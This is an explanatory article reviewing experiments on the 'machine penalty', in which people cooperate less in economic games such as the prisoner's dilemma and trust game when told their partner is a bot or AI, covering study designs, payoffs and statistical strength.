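# Does It Matter Whether People Think a Chatbot Is Human? Experiments on Cooperation, Trust and Sharing

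## The games, and what it means to cooperate with a machine

Psychologists and economists have studied for decades how people treat computers that take the place of another person. Much of this research uses economic games, short tasks in which the choices of two or more players decide how much money each takes home. The experimenters tell players that their partner is a human or a machine, then compare how they play. People often play differently even when both partners behave identically, and in many experiments they give the machine less. This matters to chatbot designers, who have to decide whether a program should tell people what it is.

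In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had American online workers play a game in which their partner could have ended it at once, with 30 points for each player, but had left the decision to them. They could share the gains, so that both players got 70 points, or take 100 and leave their partner with nothing. Some participants had read that the partner "is reading the same instructions as you", and others that it was "artificial intelligence software that makes its own choices". The software cooperated about as often as human players had, and its help was worth as many points as theirs, but participants returned the favour far less often when it came from the software.

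In these studies, cooperating means choosing the option that serves both players, and defecting means choosing the one that serves oneself but leaves the other worse off. In a social dilemma, each person gains by acting selfishly, but all do better if all cooperate. A partner's label is what experimenters tell participants the partner is ("human", "bot" or "AI"), whether or not it is true.

### Two players, two options

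The games differ in what makes cooperation costly or risky, and these differences help to explain why people cooperate less with machines. In three of the games that Karpus and colleagues used, both players choose at the same time, without knowing the other's choice. Each point was worth two US cents. Each cell below gives the participant's points first, then the partner's.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
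|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 70, 70 | 70, 70 | 100, 100 |
| Participant cooperates, partner defects | 0, 100 | 20, 100 | 0, 50 |
| Participant defects, partner cooperates | 100, 0 | 100, 20 | 50, 0 |
| Both defect | 30, 30 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 100 points instead of 70 if the partner cooperates, and 30 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defecting therefore gains 30 points whatever the partner does, so a player who cares only about money has no reason to think about the partner. But two such players earn 30 points each, when they could have earned 70 by cooperating. A simpler way to describe the game is that both players start with 30 points, and each can cooperate by giving up all 30 so that the partner receives 70.

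Selfish players should still defect when a game has several rounds, as long as both know which round is the last. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, which used 20 rounds, sets out the standard argument. The last round is in effect a one-shot game, so both players should defect in it. Nothing they do in round 19 can then affect round 20, so they should defect in round 19 too, and so on back to the first round. In practice people often cooperate anyway, in both one-shot and repeated games, so there is some cooperation that labeling a partner as a machine could reduce.

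In chicken, mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, and a player's best choice depends on what they expect their partner to do. Cooperating earns more if the partner defects (20 points rather than 0), and defecting earns more if the partner cooperates (100 points rather than 70). If *p* is the probability that the partner cooperates, cooperating earns 20 + 50*p* points on average and defecting earns 100*p*, so cooperating is the better choice only when *p* is below 40%.

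In the stag hunt, by contrast, a player who trusts the partner has no selfish reason to defect. Defecting earns a safe 50 points. Cooperating earns 100 if the partner cooperates too and nothing otherwise, so it earns more on average when the partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate. The game is useful because it fits the definition of a social dilemma only loosely. If people cooperate less with a machine in this game, greed is a poor explanation. A player who defects against a cooperative partner does finish ahead, by 50 points to 0, but earns 50 points less than by cooperating. Karpus and colleagues included the game partly to see whether people would give up those points to beat a machine.

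The opening example comes from the trust game, in which two players move in turn. The first player either ends the game with 30 points each or hands the decision to the second, who chooses between 70 points each and keeping 100 while the first player gets nothing. Handing over earns the first player more on average if the second player is more than about 43% likely to share (30 ÷ 70). The two roles measure different things, because a first player who expects a fair response should hand over out of self-interest alone, while a second player who shares knows the outcome and gives up 30 points to benefit the other player. Many other experiments use a version often called the "investment game", in which the first player sends any part of a sum of money, the experimenter multiplies it, usually by three, and the second player returns any share of the result.

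Even in the trust game, a first player who hands over to the second may be acting from self-interest, so the second player need not see it as a kindness. Karpus and colleagues designed the Reciprocity game, which has one more step, to remove that doubt. The first player can stop or go on, and if they go on, the second player has the same choice. If both go on, the first player chooses between two stars for each player and four stars for themselves with none for the partner. Each star was worth 50 cents. The second player can lose but not gain by going on, so a first player who then takes all four stars is exploiting a clear act of kindness. Exploitation here means defecting against a partner whom one expects to cooperate.

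### Sharing money and filling a common pool

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has no say. Because the partner can't reward or punish the dictator, the amount given away is a fairly direct measure of generosity. In the ultimatum game, the partner can reject the proposed division, in which case neither player gets anything. People regularly reject offers they find unfair, although a purely selfish partner would accept any offer above zero.

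Even in the early experiments, people did not always treat machines worse than humans. In *People's Biased Decisions to Trust and Cooperate with Agents that Express Emotions*, de Melo, Carnevale and Gratch describe an influential brain-imaging experiment in which participants were more willing to accept unfair offers from a computer than from a human. Unfair offers from humans also produced more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region that researchers associate with negative emotion. People who reject an offer punish whoever made it at their own expense, and they may see less point in doing that to a program.

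The public goods game extends the prisoner's dilemma to a group. Each member receives an endowment and decides how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it evenly among all members, whether they contributed or not:

payoff = endowment − own contribution + (multiplier ÷ group size) × total contributions

Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, had groups of four play 20 rounds with a multiplier of 1.6. Each token a member contributes returns 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4 tokens to that member, a net loss of 0.6, while the group gains 0.6. Suppose everyone starts with 20 tokens. If nobody contributes, each member keeps 20. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with 32. If one member keeps all 20 while the other three contribute everything, that member ends with 44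 and the others with 24 each. Individual and group interests conflict in this way whenever the multiplier is larger than one and smaller than the number of players.

These games measure different kinds of behaviour, not just general friendliness towards the partner. For example, someone can rely on a machine completely and still give it nothing. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, a review of 162 studies, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) count giving in dictator games as prosocial behaviour, meaning voluntary action for someone else's benefit. They analyse it separately from behavioural trust, which covers risk-taking and reliance on a partner under uncertainty, and from strategic economic behaviour, which covers deliberate choices that take account of how the players' payoffs depend on each other.

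### Who gains when a person cooperates with a machine

Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma above means giving up 30 points so that the partner receives 70. When the partner is human, the participant gives up 60 cents and another person gets $1.40. When the partner is a program, it is less clear who gets the $1.40. In most of their experiments, Karpus and colleagues told participants only that their own points would become money. In one variant, they added that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. Without such a rule, a participant who defects against the program may reasonably think they have taken nothing from anyone. Karpus and colleagues grant that exploiting an AI that feels nothing may often be rational. Lower cooperation with a machine in a one-shot game is therefore not an error in itself, and it does not show hostility.

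In repeated games, by contrast, refusing to cooperate can cost the participant money. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, each player earned 6 points per round for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 10 and the partner nothing. The program defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move, a strategy known as tit-for-tat. Over 20 rounds, a participant who always cooperated would have earned 114 points and one who always defected only 60, so even someone who didn't care about machines had a good reason to cooperate with this one.

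Researchers use the term "machine penalty" for a pattern found in many of these games. Makovi and colleagues define it as people cooperating less when they believe their partner is a machine than when they believe their partner is human. People still cooperate with supposed machines some of the time. The definition depends on people's beliefs about their partner, which may be wrong.

Makovi and colleagues treat the machine penalty as conceptually unrelated to algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm's forecasts or advice, which can persist even after they see the algorithm outperform them. Both are still ways in which people respond less favorably to machines, as is the dislike of letting machines make moral decisions. A person who ignores a good forecast doubts the machine's ability and mainly harms themselves, but a person need not doubt the machine at all to defect in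 the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, confidence that the machine will cooperate makes defecting attractive. Better performance might therefore reduce algorithm aversion, but there is no reason to expect it to reduce a machine penalty.

### Social habit, or no one to hurt

It was once an open question whether there should be a machine penalty at all. From the early 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford argued that people apply the habits of social life to machines, a view they called "computers are social actors". In *Computers Are Social Actors*, presented at a Stanford seminar, Nass (1992) described experiments in which people with plenty of computer experience judged a computer's performance by social rules, such as the rule that praise from others is worth more than self-praise. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, later argued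 that people do this mindlessly, knowing that a computer does not warrant human treatment but acting as if it did.

*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) describes the experiment closest to the subject of cooperation. In it, 56 students ranked twelve items by their value for desert survival, discussed each item with a computer through typed messages, and then ranked the items again. The computer's text was identical for everyone. Half of the students learned that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that they would be evaluated only on their own work. Those who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team, described themselves as more cooperative, rated the computer's information as better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. Calling the student and computer the "blue team" had no such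 effect.

Every student in that experiment worked with a computer, however, so although the results show that shared fate affects people in the same direction with a computer as with human teammates, they cannot show that the effect is as large. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) pointed out that many studies in this tradition had no human comparison group, and that those that did tended to find considerably weaker social behaviour towards computers than towards people.

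Sara Kiesler, Lee Sproull and Keith Waters compared human and computer partners in a prisoner's dilemma experiment published in 1996. Participants talked with their partner before choosing, and could promise to cooperate. They kept their promises to a text-only computer about as well as they kept them to a person, but less well to a computer with a more human-like appearance. This contradicted the expectation that people would treat a computer more like a person if it had human features. A later experiment with promises, *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), also found little difference between human and AI partners. Over six rounds, about 60 to 80% of participants proposed, promised and chose cooperation when either kind of partner did the same.

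*Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* (Cogoni, Fiuza and colleagues, 2023) offers further support for the social view. Its 41 participants, all men, played 30 rounds each against a supposed human, a computer and a roulette wheel. The same program made the choices for all three. The men cooperated about equally with the human and the computer, and 38% more often with the human than with the roulette wheel. The sample is too small to exclude a modest difference between human and computer. The participants also always moved first, so they could never exploit a partner who had already cooperated. They may simply have expected a computer, unlike a roulette wheel, to respond to what they did.

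Some early evidence also pointed the other way. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz repeated the desert task in 2003 with 130 students, who all received replies from the same script. Some believed the replies came from a program, and others believed they came from a student in the next room. Those who thought their partner was human wrote longer comments (35 words on average against 28) and made over four times as many remarks about the relationship, including compliments, questions, personal disclosures and a few hostile remarks. The belief changed how much social effort participants made, but not how expert they judged their partner to be.

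De Melo and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from their repeated game, in which the partner had an animated face. When the partner was labelled a human, participants cooperated in 73% of rounds if it smiled after mutual cooperation and looked guilty after exploiting them, against 55% if its expressions signalled the opposite. When the partner was labelled a computer, the figures were 64% and 54%, and only the difference for the "human" was statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because neither overall cooperation nor the effect of the expressions differed reliably between the labels.

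De Melo and colleagues contrast the social actors view with social influence theory, which holds that the more people believe a human controls a virtual figure, the more it influences them. In the version that Zhou and colleagues describe, this belief affects deliberate responses but not automatic, low-level reactions. That could reconcile some of the findings, because being polite to a computer takes no thought and requires no sacrifice, whereas people in an economic game can see in advance how much they would give up by being kind.

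The opposing view is that people hold back from cooperating with machines because no one is there to be hurt. People cooperate with one another partly to avoid guilt or an angry look, and as Karpus and colleagues observe, a self-driving car cannot give us an angry look. People might also hold back out of distrust, if they expect a machine to be selfish and want to protect themselves. These explanations predict different results across the games. If people carry their social habits over to machines, labelling the partner human or machine should make no difference in any game. If they distrust machines, they should cooperate less in the stag hunt and as first player in the trust game, where cooperating means relying on the partner, and if anything more in chicken. If they have no qualms about exploiting a machine, cooperation should change little in the stag hunt and among first players in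 the trust game, but it should drop in chicken, in the prisoner's dilemma and above all among second players in the trust game, who already know that the machine has cooperated.

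## Separating what a partner is from what people are told it is

Researchers can only test these predictions if the supposed human and the supposed machine play the same way, and in many experiments they don't. In *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior*, participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma of about 50 rounds and cooperated more with another participant than with a computer. The computer played tit-for-tat in 80% of rounds, while the human partners played as they liked. People may have cooperated less with the computer because they knew what it was, or because its moves gave them less reason to cooperate. In interviews afterwards, some participants said they could influence a human's decisions but not the computer's, which they believed were random.

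Older research has the same weakness. *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviews 90 experiments with computer players and concludes that people act more selfishly and more rationally with them and can often exploit them. But whether a program is easy to exploit depends on how it plays, and people might exploit a weak human player too.

### Four cells instead of two

The solution is to vary what the partner is independently of what participants read about it. Some of the people who play with a human read that their partner is human, and others read that it is a bot. Likewise, some of the people who play with a bot read that it is a bot, and others read that it is human. This "crossed" design produces four groups, or cells. In the table below, each letter stands for the percentage of decisions in which participants in that cell cooperate.

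| | Label: human | Label: bot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is a human | A | B |
| Partner is a bot | C | D |

Everyone in the same column has read the same label, so a difference between the rows comes from how the partners play. C − A and D − B both estimate this behaviour effect. Everyone in the same row has the same kind of partner, so a difference between the columns comes from the label. This label effect is A − B for human partners and C − D for bots, and a positive number means a machine penalty. Researchers can average the two label effects if they are similar, but otherwise the label matters more with one kind of partner than with the other.

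An experiment that gives everyone the truth has only cells A and D, and the difference between those two mixes both effects:

D − A = (C − A) − (C − D)

The gap between a known bot and a known human is the behaviour effect minus the label effect. A bot that plays well can therefore offset the label penalty, and one that plays badly can make it look as if there is a label penalty when there is none.

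This distinction matters for new experiments with language models. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory and told them truthfully whether their partner was a person or an AI. When participants could chat with their partner before every round, they cooperated about 8 percentage points more with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 than with another person, a difference of borderline statistical significance. But GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. Compared with a person's behavior, its behavior may have raised cooperation by 8 points while the label had no effect, or by 18 points while the label lowered it by 10. Anwar and Georgalos report no evidence of a machine penalty. Their result shows that a declared AI can get as much cooperation as a person, which may be all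 that its developer wants to know, but it doesn't show that the label had no effect.

The subtraction isolates the label's effect best in one-shot games, because partners in a repeated game react to each other. A participant who defects in round 2 because they think they are facing a bot may provoke a defection in round 3, which gives the participant a better reason to defect in round 4. The bots in cells C and D run the same program but may eventually make different moves. A label effect measured over many rounds therefore includes the partner's reactions to the participant's moves.

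Researchers can prevent this by fixing the partner's moves in advance. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), 402 people played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner labelled human or AI. The researchers drew every partner's move at random, so only the label could make a difference. But such a partner can't reward cooperation or punish defection, so the method is of little use for studying relationships that develop over time. A compromise is to pair each label with each of several simple scripts. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* used tit-for-tat, constant cooperation, constant defection and random choice. Whatever the label, the odds that a participant cooperated were about 2.5 times as high with a tit-for-tat partner as with a random one, and a little over half as high with a partner who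 always defected as with a random one.

### Why the experimenters give false information

Running a single row of the table takes less work. If all partners are human and some participants read that theirs is a machine, A − B gives the label effect directly. Researchers have used this method in public goods games, among others. Because the partners are people, nobody has to write a program that could pass for one. However, this design can't measure the behaviour effect. It can show that people cooperate less with a supposed machine, but not whether a real machine could make up for that by playing better than a human would.

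Other researchers run only the bottom row, with one program playing under several labels. The roulette wheel experiment in the previous section worked this way.

All of these designs involve deception. If two people have the same partner, and one reads that it is a human while the other reads that it is a bot, one of them has read something false. Careful wording can't avoid this as long as both labels are specific. In the crossed design, about half of the participants, those in cells B and C, get false information. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development defended the practice in *Human-Machine Interactions*, its announcement of the experiment described below. It said that false information made it possible to find out both whether people are prejudiced against supposed bots and whether a bot does worse if it discloses that it is a bot.

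Experimental economists generally avoid deception, because participants who expect to be deceived may stop believing true instructions. Participants who are told their partner is human but suspect a bot will probably play as if they had been told it was a bot, which makes the measured effect of the label smaller than the effect of believing it.

Experiments can avoid an outright falsehood by not telling some participants what their partner is, but they then answer a different question, because they compare people who know with people who have to guess. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, an experiment with 1,152 Chinese students, gave some participants a truthful label and told the others only that they were interacting with "intelligent machines or humans". *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, a study of how people follow a crowd, replaced the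 word "Bot" with "Player" for half of its roughly 2,000 participants. If 60% of the uninformed participants assume that they are playing with a person, and the rest behave as if they knew the truth, the comparison measures only 60% of the label effect. That is still useful to a company deciding whether to mention that its agent is a bot, since customers who weren't told would also be guessing.

Even a well-run crossed design measures the effect of a word as participants understand it, and "bot" can mean several things to them. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) reviewed the instructions of more than 160 studies and found that the studies differed drastically in what happens to the machine's earnings and in what participants learn about this. In their own experiment, with 1,198 people, participants showed much more concern for a machine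 partner when they knew a human would receive its earnings than when they knew nobody would. Unless the instructions specify where the machine's earnings go, a label effect may partly reflect participants' assumptions about this.

### A bot that could pass as a person

The best-known crossed experiment is by Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. The researchers were responding to the controversy over Google Duplex, a 2018 automated assistant that booked appointments by phone in a realistic voice, with hesitations. Critics wanted such systems to identify themselves as machines at the start of a call, and the researchers tested whether this disclosure would reduce cooperation.

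The researchers recruited 698 people in the United States and Canada through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in five sessions between December 2017 and January 2018. Each person played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner, without being able to talk. Of the 350 people with a human partner, 170 were told it was human and 180 that it was a bot. Of the 348 people with a bot partner, 188 were told it was a bot and 160 that it was human. After the game, the researchers asked participants what they had been told about their partner, and excluded the ten who could not recall it, along with those people's partners. This check only tested whether participants remembered the label, so some of those who remained may have doubted it.

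The bots ran S++, a learning algorithm from Crandall's *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (2014). Before the game starts, S++ uses the payoffs to work out a set of simple strategies, called experts, and during play it learns only which of them to use. For the prisoner's dilemma, Crandall lists four "leaders" and eight "followers". A leader aims at a particular outcome, such as mutual cooperation. If the partner gains by departing from it, the leader defects until the gain is gone. Most followers go along with a pattern that the partner seems to be aiming at, and one guards against the worst case.

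To choose among the experts, S++ keeps an aspiration level, which is the payoff per round that it currently treats as achievable. It also calculates each expert's potential, roughly the highest payoff per round that the expert could be expected to earn. It then goes through the following steps:

1. It sets aside every expert whose potential is below the aspiration level.
2. It picks one of the remaining experts and follows it for a number of rounds, *m*.
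3. It moves the aspiration level towards the average payoff from those rounds, *R*, and starts again.

The update in the third step is

new aspiration = λ^*m* × old aspiration + (1 − λ^*m*) × *R*

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how slowly the level changes. In the 2019 experiment the level started at 3 points, the payoff for mutual cooperation. With Crandall's original setting of λ = 0.99, five rounds that averaged only 1 point would lower it from 3 to about 2.9. S++ therefore begins with strategies that could lead to mutual cooperation, and considers less ambitious ones only after a run of disappointing payoffs. If payoffs meet the aspiration level, it keeps its current strategy.

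Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, compared S++ with 24 other algorithms, and only S++ did well on all six of their measures in short, medium and long games. It also learned within a few rounds, which matters because people won't play thousands. But across four games, S++ and its human partners achieved mutual cooperation in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of humans didn't cooperate consistently either. Mutual cooperation doubled when players could exchange messages, which the 2019 experiment didn't allow.

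In that experiment, people cooperated in 46% of decisions with bots and 41% with humans, counting both labels together. This gap developed as the game went on, because cooperation between humans declined, as it usually does, while cooperation with bots stayed about level. But throughout the game, people cooperated less with partners they were told were bots than with partners they were told were human. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues estimated that revealing a bot's identity lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points.

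They plotted the cooperation rates for the four cells without printing averages. The percentages below are rough estimates based on the published figures and the assumption that the label lowered cooperation by ten percentage points with both kinds of partner.

| | Label: human | Label: bot |
|---|---|---|
| Partner is a human | 170 people, about 46% | 180 people, about 36% |
| Partner is a bot | 160 people, about 51% | 188 people, about 41% |

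S++ encouraged more cooperation than a real human did, but only when people were told it was human. With truthful labels alone, the researchers would have compared 41% cooperation with known bots to 46% with known humans, and might have concluded that S++ was worse than people at encouraging cooperation, when it was actually better. The five-point gap is an average over the whole game. By the end, known bots had caught up with known humans because cooperation between humans had fallen.

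The label effect is statistically significant (p < 0.001). It is less certain that the effect was equal in both rows, because the main regression had no term for a difference between them. The cost in money is also uncertain. Participants who cooperated more earned more (the correlation was 0.58 with a bot partner and 0.52 with a human one), but some may have cooperated because their partner was already cooperating.

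### When the label starts to matter

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also analysed the first three rounds separately, controlling for how often the partner had cooperated so far. The first two rows of the table give their coefficients and standard errors on the log-odds scale. The last row converts the label coefficients into percentages for someone with a 50% chance of cooperating with a partner labelled a bot.

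| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label "human" instead of "bot" | 0.13 ± 0.15 | 0.47 ± 0.16 | 0.40 ± 0.16 |
| Each earlier cooperative move by the partner | – | 0.98 ± 0.16 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| Chance of cooperating with a supposed human | 53% | 62% | 60% |

The label made no significant difference in round 1, when participants had nothing else to go on, but it did in rounds 2 and 3, after the partner had made a move. The gap appeared whether that move was cooperative or not. This suggests that the label changes how people respond to what a partner does. If people simply expected bots to defect, or cared less about them from the outset, they should have cooperated less with them in round 1 too. They may be slower to return a bot's cooperation and to forgive its defections. That would fit the trust game at the beginning of the first section, in which participants kept all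 the points after the software had done them a favour.

In round 2, the partner's first move influenced people about twice as much as the label did. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, treats responding to a partner's actions and feeling obliged to reciprocate as separate components of cooperation, which makes sense of this result. On this view, a participant can adjust to a bot's strategy for their own benefit without feeling that they owe it anything.

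The timing is weaker evidence than it appears. An effect can be significant in one round and not in another even if it is the same size in both. The coefficients for rounds 1 and 2 differ by 0.34, only about one and a half standard errors if the estimates are treated as independent. On the scale used in the table's last row, the round 1 data are compatible with values from 46% to 60%, and the upper end of that range is as large as the estimate for round 3. From the start, the label may have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect.

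### Advice that changed nothing

The researchers found no sign that the label effect changed over the 50 rounds, though they had hoped people would warm to the known bots as they played. "No matter what the algorithm did, people just stuck to their prejudice," Talal Rahwan, one of the paper's senior authors, said in Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots*.

"Prejudice" may be too strong a word, because the known bots and the disguised bots did not stay equally cooperative. The aspiration level of S++ fell during games with people, and it fell further when participants knew they were playing with a bot, because those participants defected more. A lower aspiration level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation. People who distrusted the bot at first may therefore have ended up with a less cooperative partner, partly because of their own defections. The experiment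 can't show how they would have treated a bot that stayed equally cooperative under both labels.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried giving simple advice to another 190 people who knew their partner was a bot. Before the game, these people read that, according to the data, players get better results when they treat a bot like a person. They cooperated about as little as those who knew their partner was a bot but got no advice. If people cooperated less with known bots only because they were wrong about what gets better results, a believable correction should have increased cooperation. However, the advice was a single sentence, with no supporting evidence and no reminder during the game, and participants may not have believed it or remembered it by round 20. With groups of 188 and 190 people, the experiment could also have missed an improvement of a few percentage points. The result rules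 out this kind of brief advice as an easy fix, but longer explanations, practice rounds or a bot that states its own intentions might do better.

### How far the result reaches

The participants were North American online workers, and their partner only chose between two options. The bot needed no skill to pass as human, because a human partner would have looked the same on the screen. A voice on the phone has to sound human for minutes at a time, and it can also explain itself, apologise or make a promise. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues acknowledge that their setup is far from capturing an interaction with a system like Duplex. S++, which had no language, is also old technology, and people's ideas about what a "bot" can do have surely changed since the winter of 2017.

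"Efficiency" in this experiment means the participant's rate of cooperation in a social dilemma. The paper does not measure speed, accuracy or customer satisfaction. It suggests that disclosure might help in one case, because people may find it easier to give negative feedback to a bot when they don't have to worry about embarrassing it. The paper also raises the question of whether society might accept some concealment for the sake of cooperation, but a ten-point difference in one game can't answer that. *Human bias burdens bots* (el-Showk, 2019) quotes Rahwan as calling it "an open research question" which applications involve this tradeoff.

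No direct replication of the four-cell experiment appears to have been published. *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is among the closest studies, but it is small and covers only the bottom row. Thirty young adults played three games of 50 rounds against GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, under three labels, with an experimenter posing as the human player. They cooperated in 54.0% of rounds with the supposed human, 47.5% with a supposed rule-based program and 47.7% with a declared language model. This gap of six or seven points is in the same direction as the 2019 result but somewhat smaller. It came mainly from the 15 men, who cooperated in 58% of rounds with the "human" and 42% with the "rule-based" program. The overall gap is only just statistically significant. The evidence that the labels affected men and women differently is stronger (p < 0.001), though it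 comes from only 15 people of each sex.

Larger studies that vary both the label and the scripted strategy have had mixed results. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* reports a difference between bots and supposed humans, in line with earlier research. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), three people played a public goods game with a program labelled human or AI, and the group's behaviour predicted cooperation but the label did not. However, participants saw only the group's total contributions, so they couldn't tell what the program had contributed or reciprocate it.

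## Why people cooperate less with a known machine

People may cooperate less with a known machine because they distrust it, or because they feel less bad about exploiting it. The difference matters to anyone building such a machine, because a record of reliable cooperation should reduce distrust but could also encourage exploitation. People can only exploit a partner they expect to cooperate. Both explanations predict more defection in the prisoner's dilemma, so researchers need to know whether participants expected the machine to cooperate, as well as how often they cooperated themselves.

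In their 2021 experiments, Karpus and colleagues had each participant play one game, once, and predict whether the partner would cooperate. Participants also rated their confidence in the prediction. Some made the prediction before choosing and others afterwards, and the order made no difference to how often they cooperated. Participants who faced an AI read that its developers wanted it to reason similarly to humans, and it did cooperate about as often as people had.

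### Choices and expectations side by side

In each cell below, the first percentage is for participants with a human partner and the second is for those with an AI partner. The last column covers only participants who expected their partner to cooperate.

| Game and role | Cooperated | Expected cooperation | Cooperated when expecting cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74%, 78% | 56%, 55% | 91%, 86% |
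| Trust game, second player | 75%, 34% | 79%, 83% | 80%, 35% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49%, 36% | 59%, 52% | 71%, 54% |
| Chicken | 69%, 56% | 67%, 70% | 73%, 57% |
| Stag hunt | 86%, 80% | 78%, 79% | 98%, 91% |

The middle column is evidence against the distrust explanation, because expectations did not differ significantly between human and AI partners in any game. First players in the trust game also acted on their expectations with money at stake. They risked 30 points by handing the decision to the second player, and did so about as often with an AI as with a human. Schniter, Shields and Sznycer (2019), in *Trust in humans and robots*, likewise found that people invested similar amounts in humans and in robots that imitated human decisions.

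Among second players, 55 out of 73 shared the gains with a human partner, but only 26 out of 77 did with an AI. They made this choice after their partner had already cooperated, so distrust can't explain the difference.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the players choose at the same time, so expectations could matter. Participants expected slightly less cooperation from the AI than from a human (52% against 59%). Among people who expected defection, few cooperated with either partner: 7 out of 41 with a human and 8 out of 49 with an AI. The whole difference in behavior comes from people who expected cooperation. If those facing the AI had responded to their expectations as those facing a human did, about 45% would have cooperated, but only 36% did. Lower expectations therefore account for about 4 points of the 13-point gap in cooperation, and a different response to the same expectation accounts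 for the other 9. Even the 4 points may be too many, since some people who had decided to defect may have said they expected defection to justify their choice.

The game of Chicken is a cleaner test of whether distrust explains the difference, because distrusting the AI should have made people cooperate with it more, yet they cooperated less. People might also have defected because they were especially confident that the AI would give way, but confidence ratings did not differ significantly between human and AI partners in Chicken or the prisoner's dilemma.

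### What the stag hunt rules out

In chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, people might defect against machines to beat them rather than to earn more money. In the stag hunt, people have to give up half of their own earnings to beat a cooperative partner. If they mainly wanted to beat the machine, many should have given up the money.

Overall cooperation was 86% with humans and 80% with the AI, which is not a significant difference. Among participants who expected cooperation, only 2 out of 82 defected against a human and 7 out of 79 against the AI. That difference is significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.038), but Karpus and colleagues attribute it to lower confidence that the AI would cooperate. If they are right, people did distrust the AI a little in the game where a cooperator who guesses wrong loses the most compared with playing safe. A desire to win may also have led a few people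 to defect. Neither motive seems strong enough to explain the much larger gap among second players in the trust game.

People cooperated equally with AI and human partners but thought about them differently. When explaining their choices, those who had cooperated with an AI were more likely to mention their own interests, while those who had cooperated with a human were more likely to mention both players' interests.

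Seeing the AI as an outsider also does not explain why participants cooperated less with it. People tend to cooperate less with members of another group because they expect less cooperation in return, but participants in these experiments did not expect the AI to cooperate less.

### Exploiting a clear kindness

In the Reciprocity game, the partner can't gain by going on, so the participant can't attribute the partner's cooperation to self-interest. Going on at the first step only makes sense for a participant who expects kindness from the partner, so this choice revealed participants' expectations without their having to state predictions. Of those with a human partner, 86% went on, compared with 91% of those with an AI. If the partner then went on too, the participant could take everything or share. With a human partner, 21 of 49 participants shared (43%), compared with 11 of 51 with an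 AI (22%).

Participants who reached this last decision had trusted their partner and had seen that trust rewarded, so a low opinion of how the AI would behave does not explain why they shared less with it. Most people took everything from human partners too, but exploitation was more common with the AI.

Other researchers have reproduced the central finding. *In bot we trust?* (2023) describes a preregistered online experiment (one whose plans the researchers recorded in advance) with 539 people. Second players in a one-shot trust game returned less to bots than to humans. People who scored high on honesty and humility returned more to both kinds of partner, but none of the personality traits that the researchers measured changed the size of the gap, and neither did general attitudes towards AI.

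### How strong the statistics are

Most of the tests in the 2021 paper are one-tailed, meaning that they count only differences in the direction the researchers predicted, which makes it easier to reach significance. The one-tailed p-value is 0.028 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.025 for chicken. A two-tailed test, which allows for a difference in either direction, gives about 0.055 and 0.051, both just above the conventional limit of 0.05. This is a good reason to be cautious about either result on its own.

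But the same pattern appeared in both the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, with different participants. Combining the two results by a standard method (adding the z-scores, 1.92 and 1.95, and dividing by √2) gives a z-score of 2.74 and a two-tailed p-value of about 0.006. The reciprocity result stays significant in a two-tailed test, with a p-value of about 0.02, and the trust game result is strong enough to be significant in either a one-tailed or a two-tailed test. The general pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although the 13-point gaps in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken are imprecise estimates.

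Karpus and colleagues also repeated the trust game with 422 people and chicken with 214, changing how they described the AI. Half of the participants read that it earned money for an institution, and the other half read nothing about how it reasoned. Neither group expected less cooperation from the AI than people expected from a human, so the high expectations did not depend on the original description, which compared the AI's reasoning to a human's. Participants still exploited the AI in the trust game. They cooperated more in chicken than before, which the researchers attributed partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative in general, perhaps because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

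### One round or many

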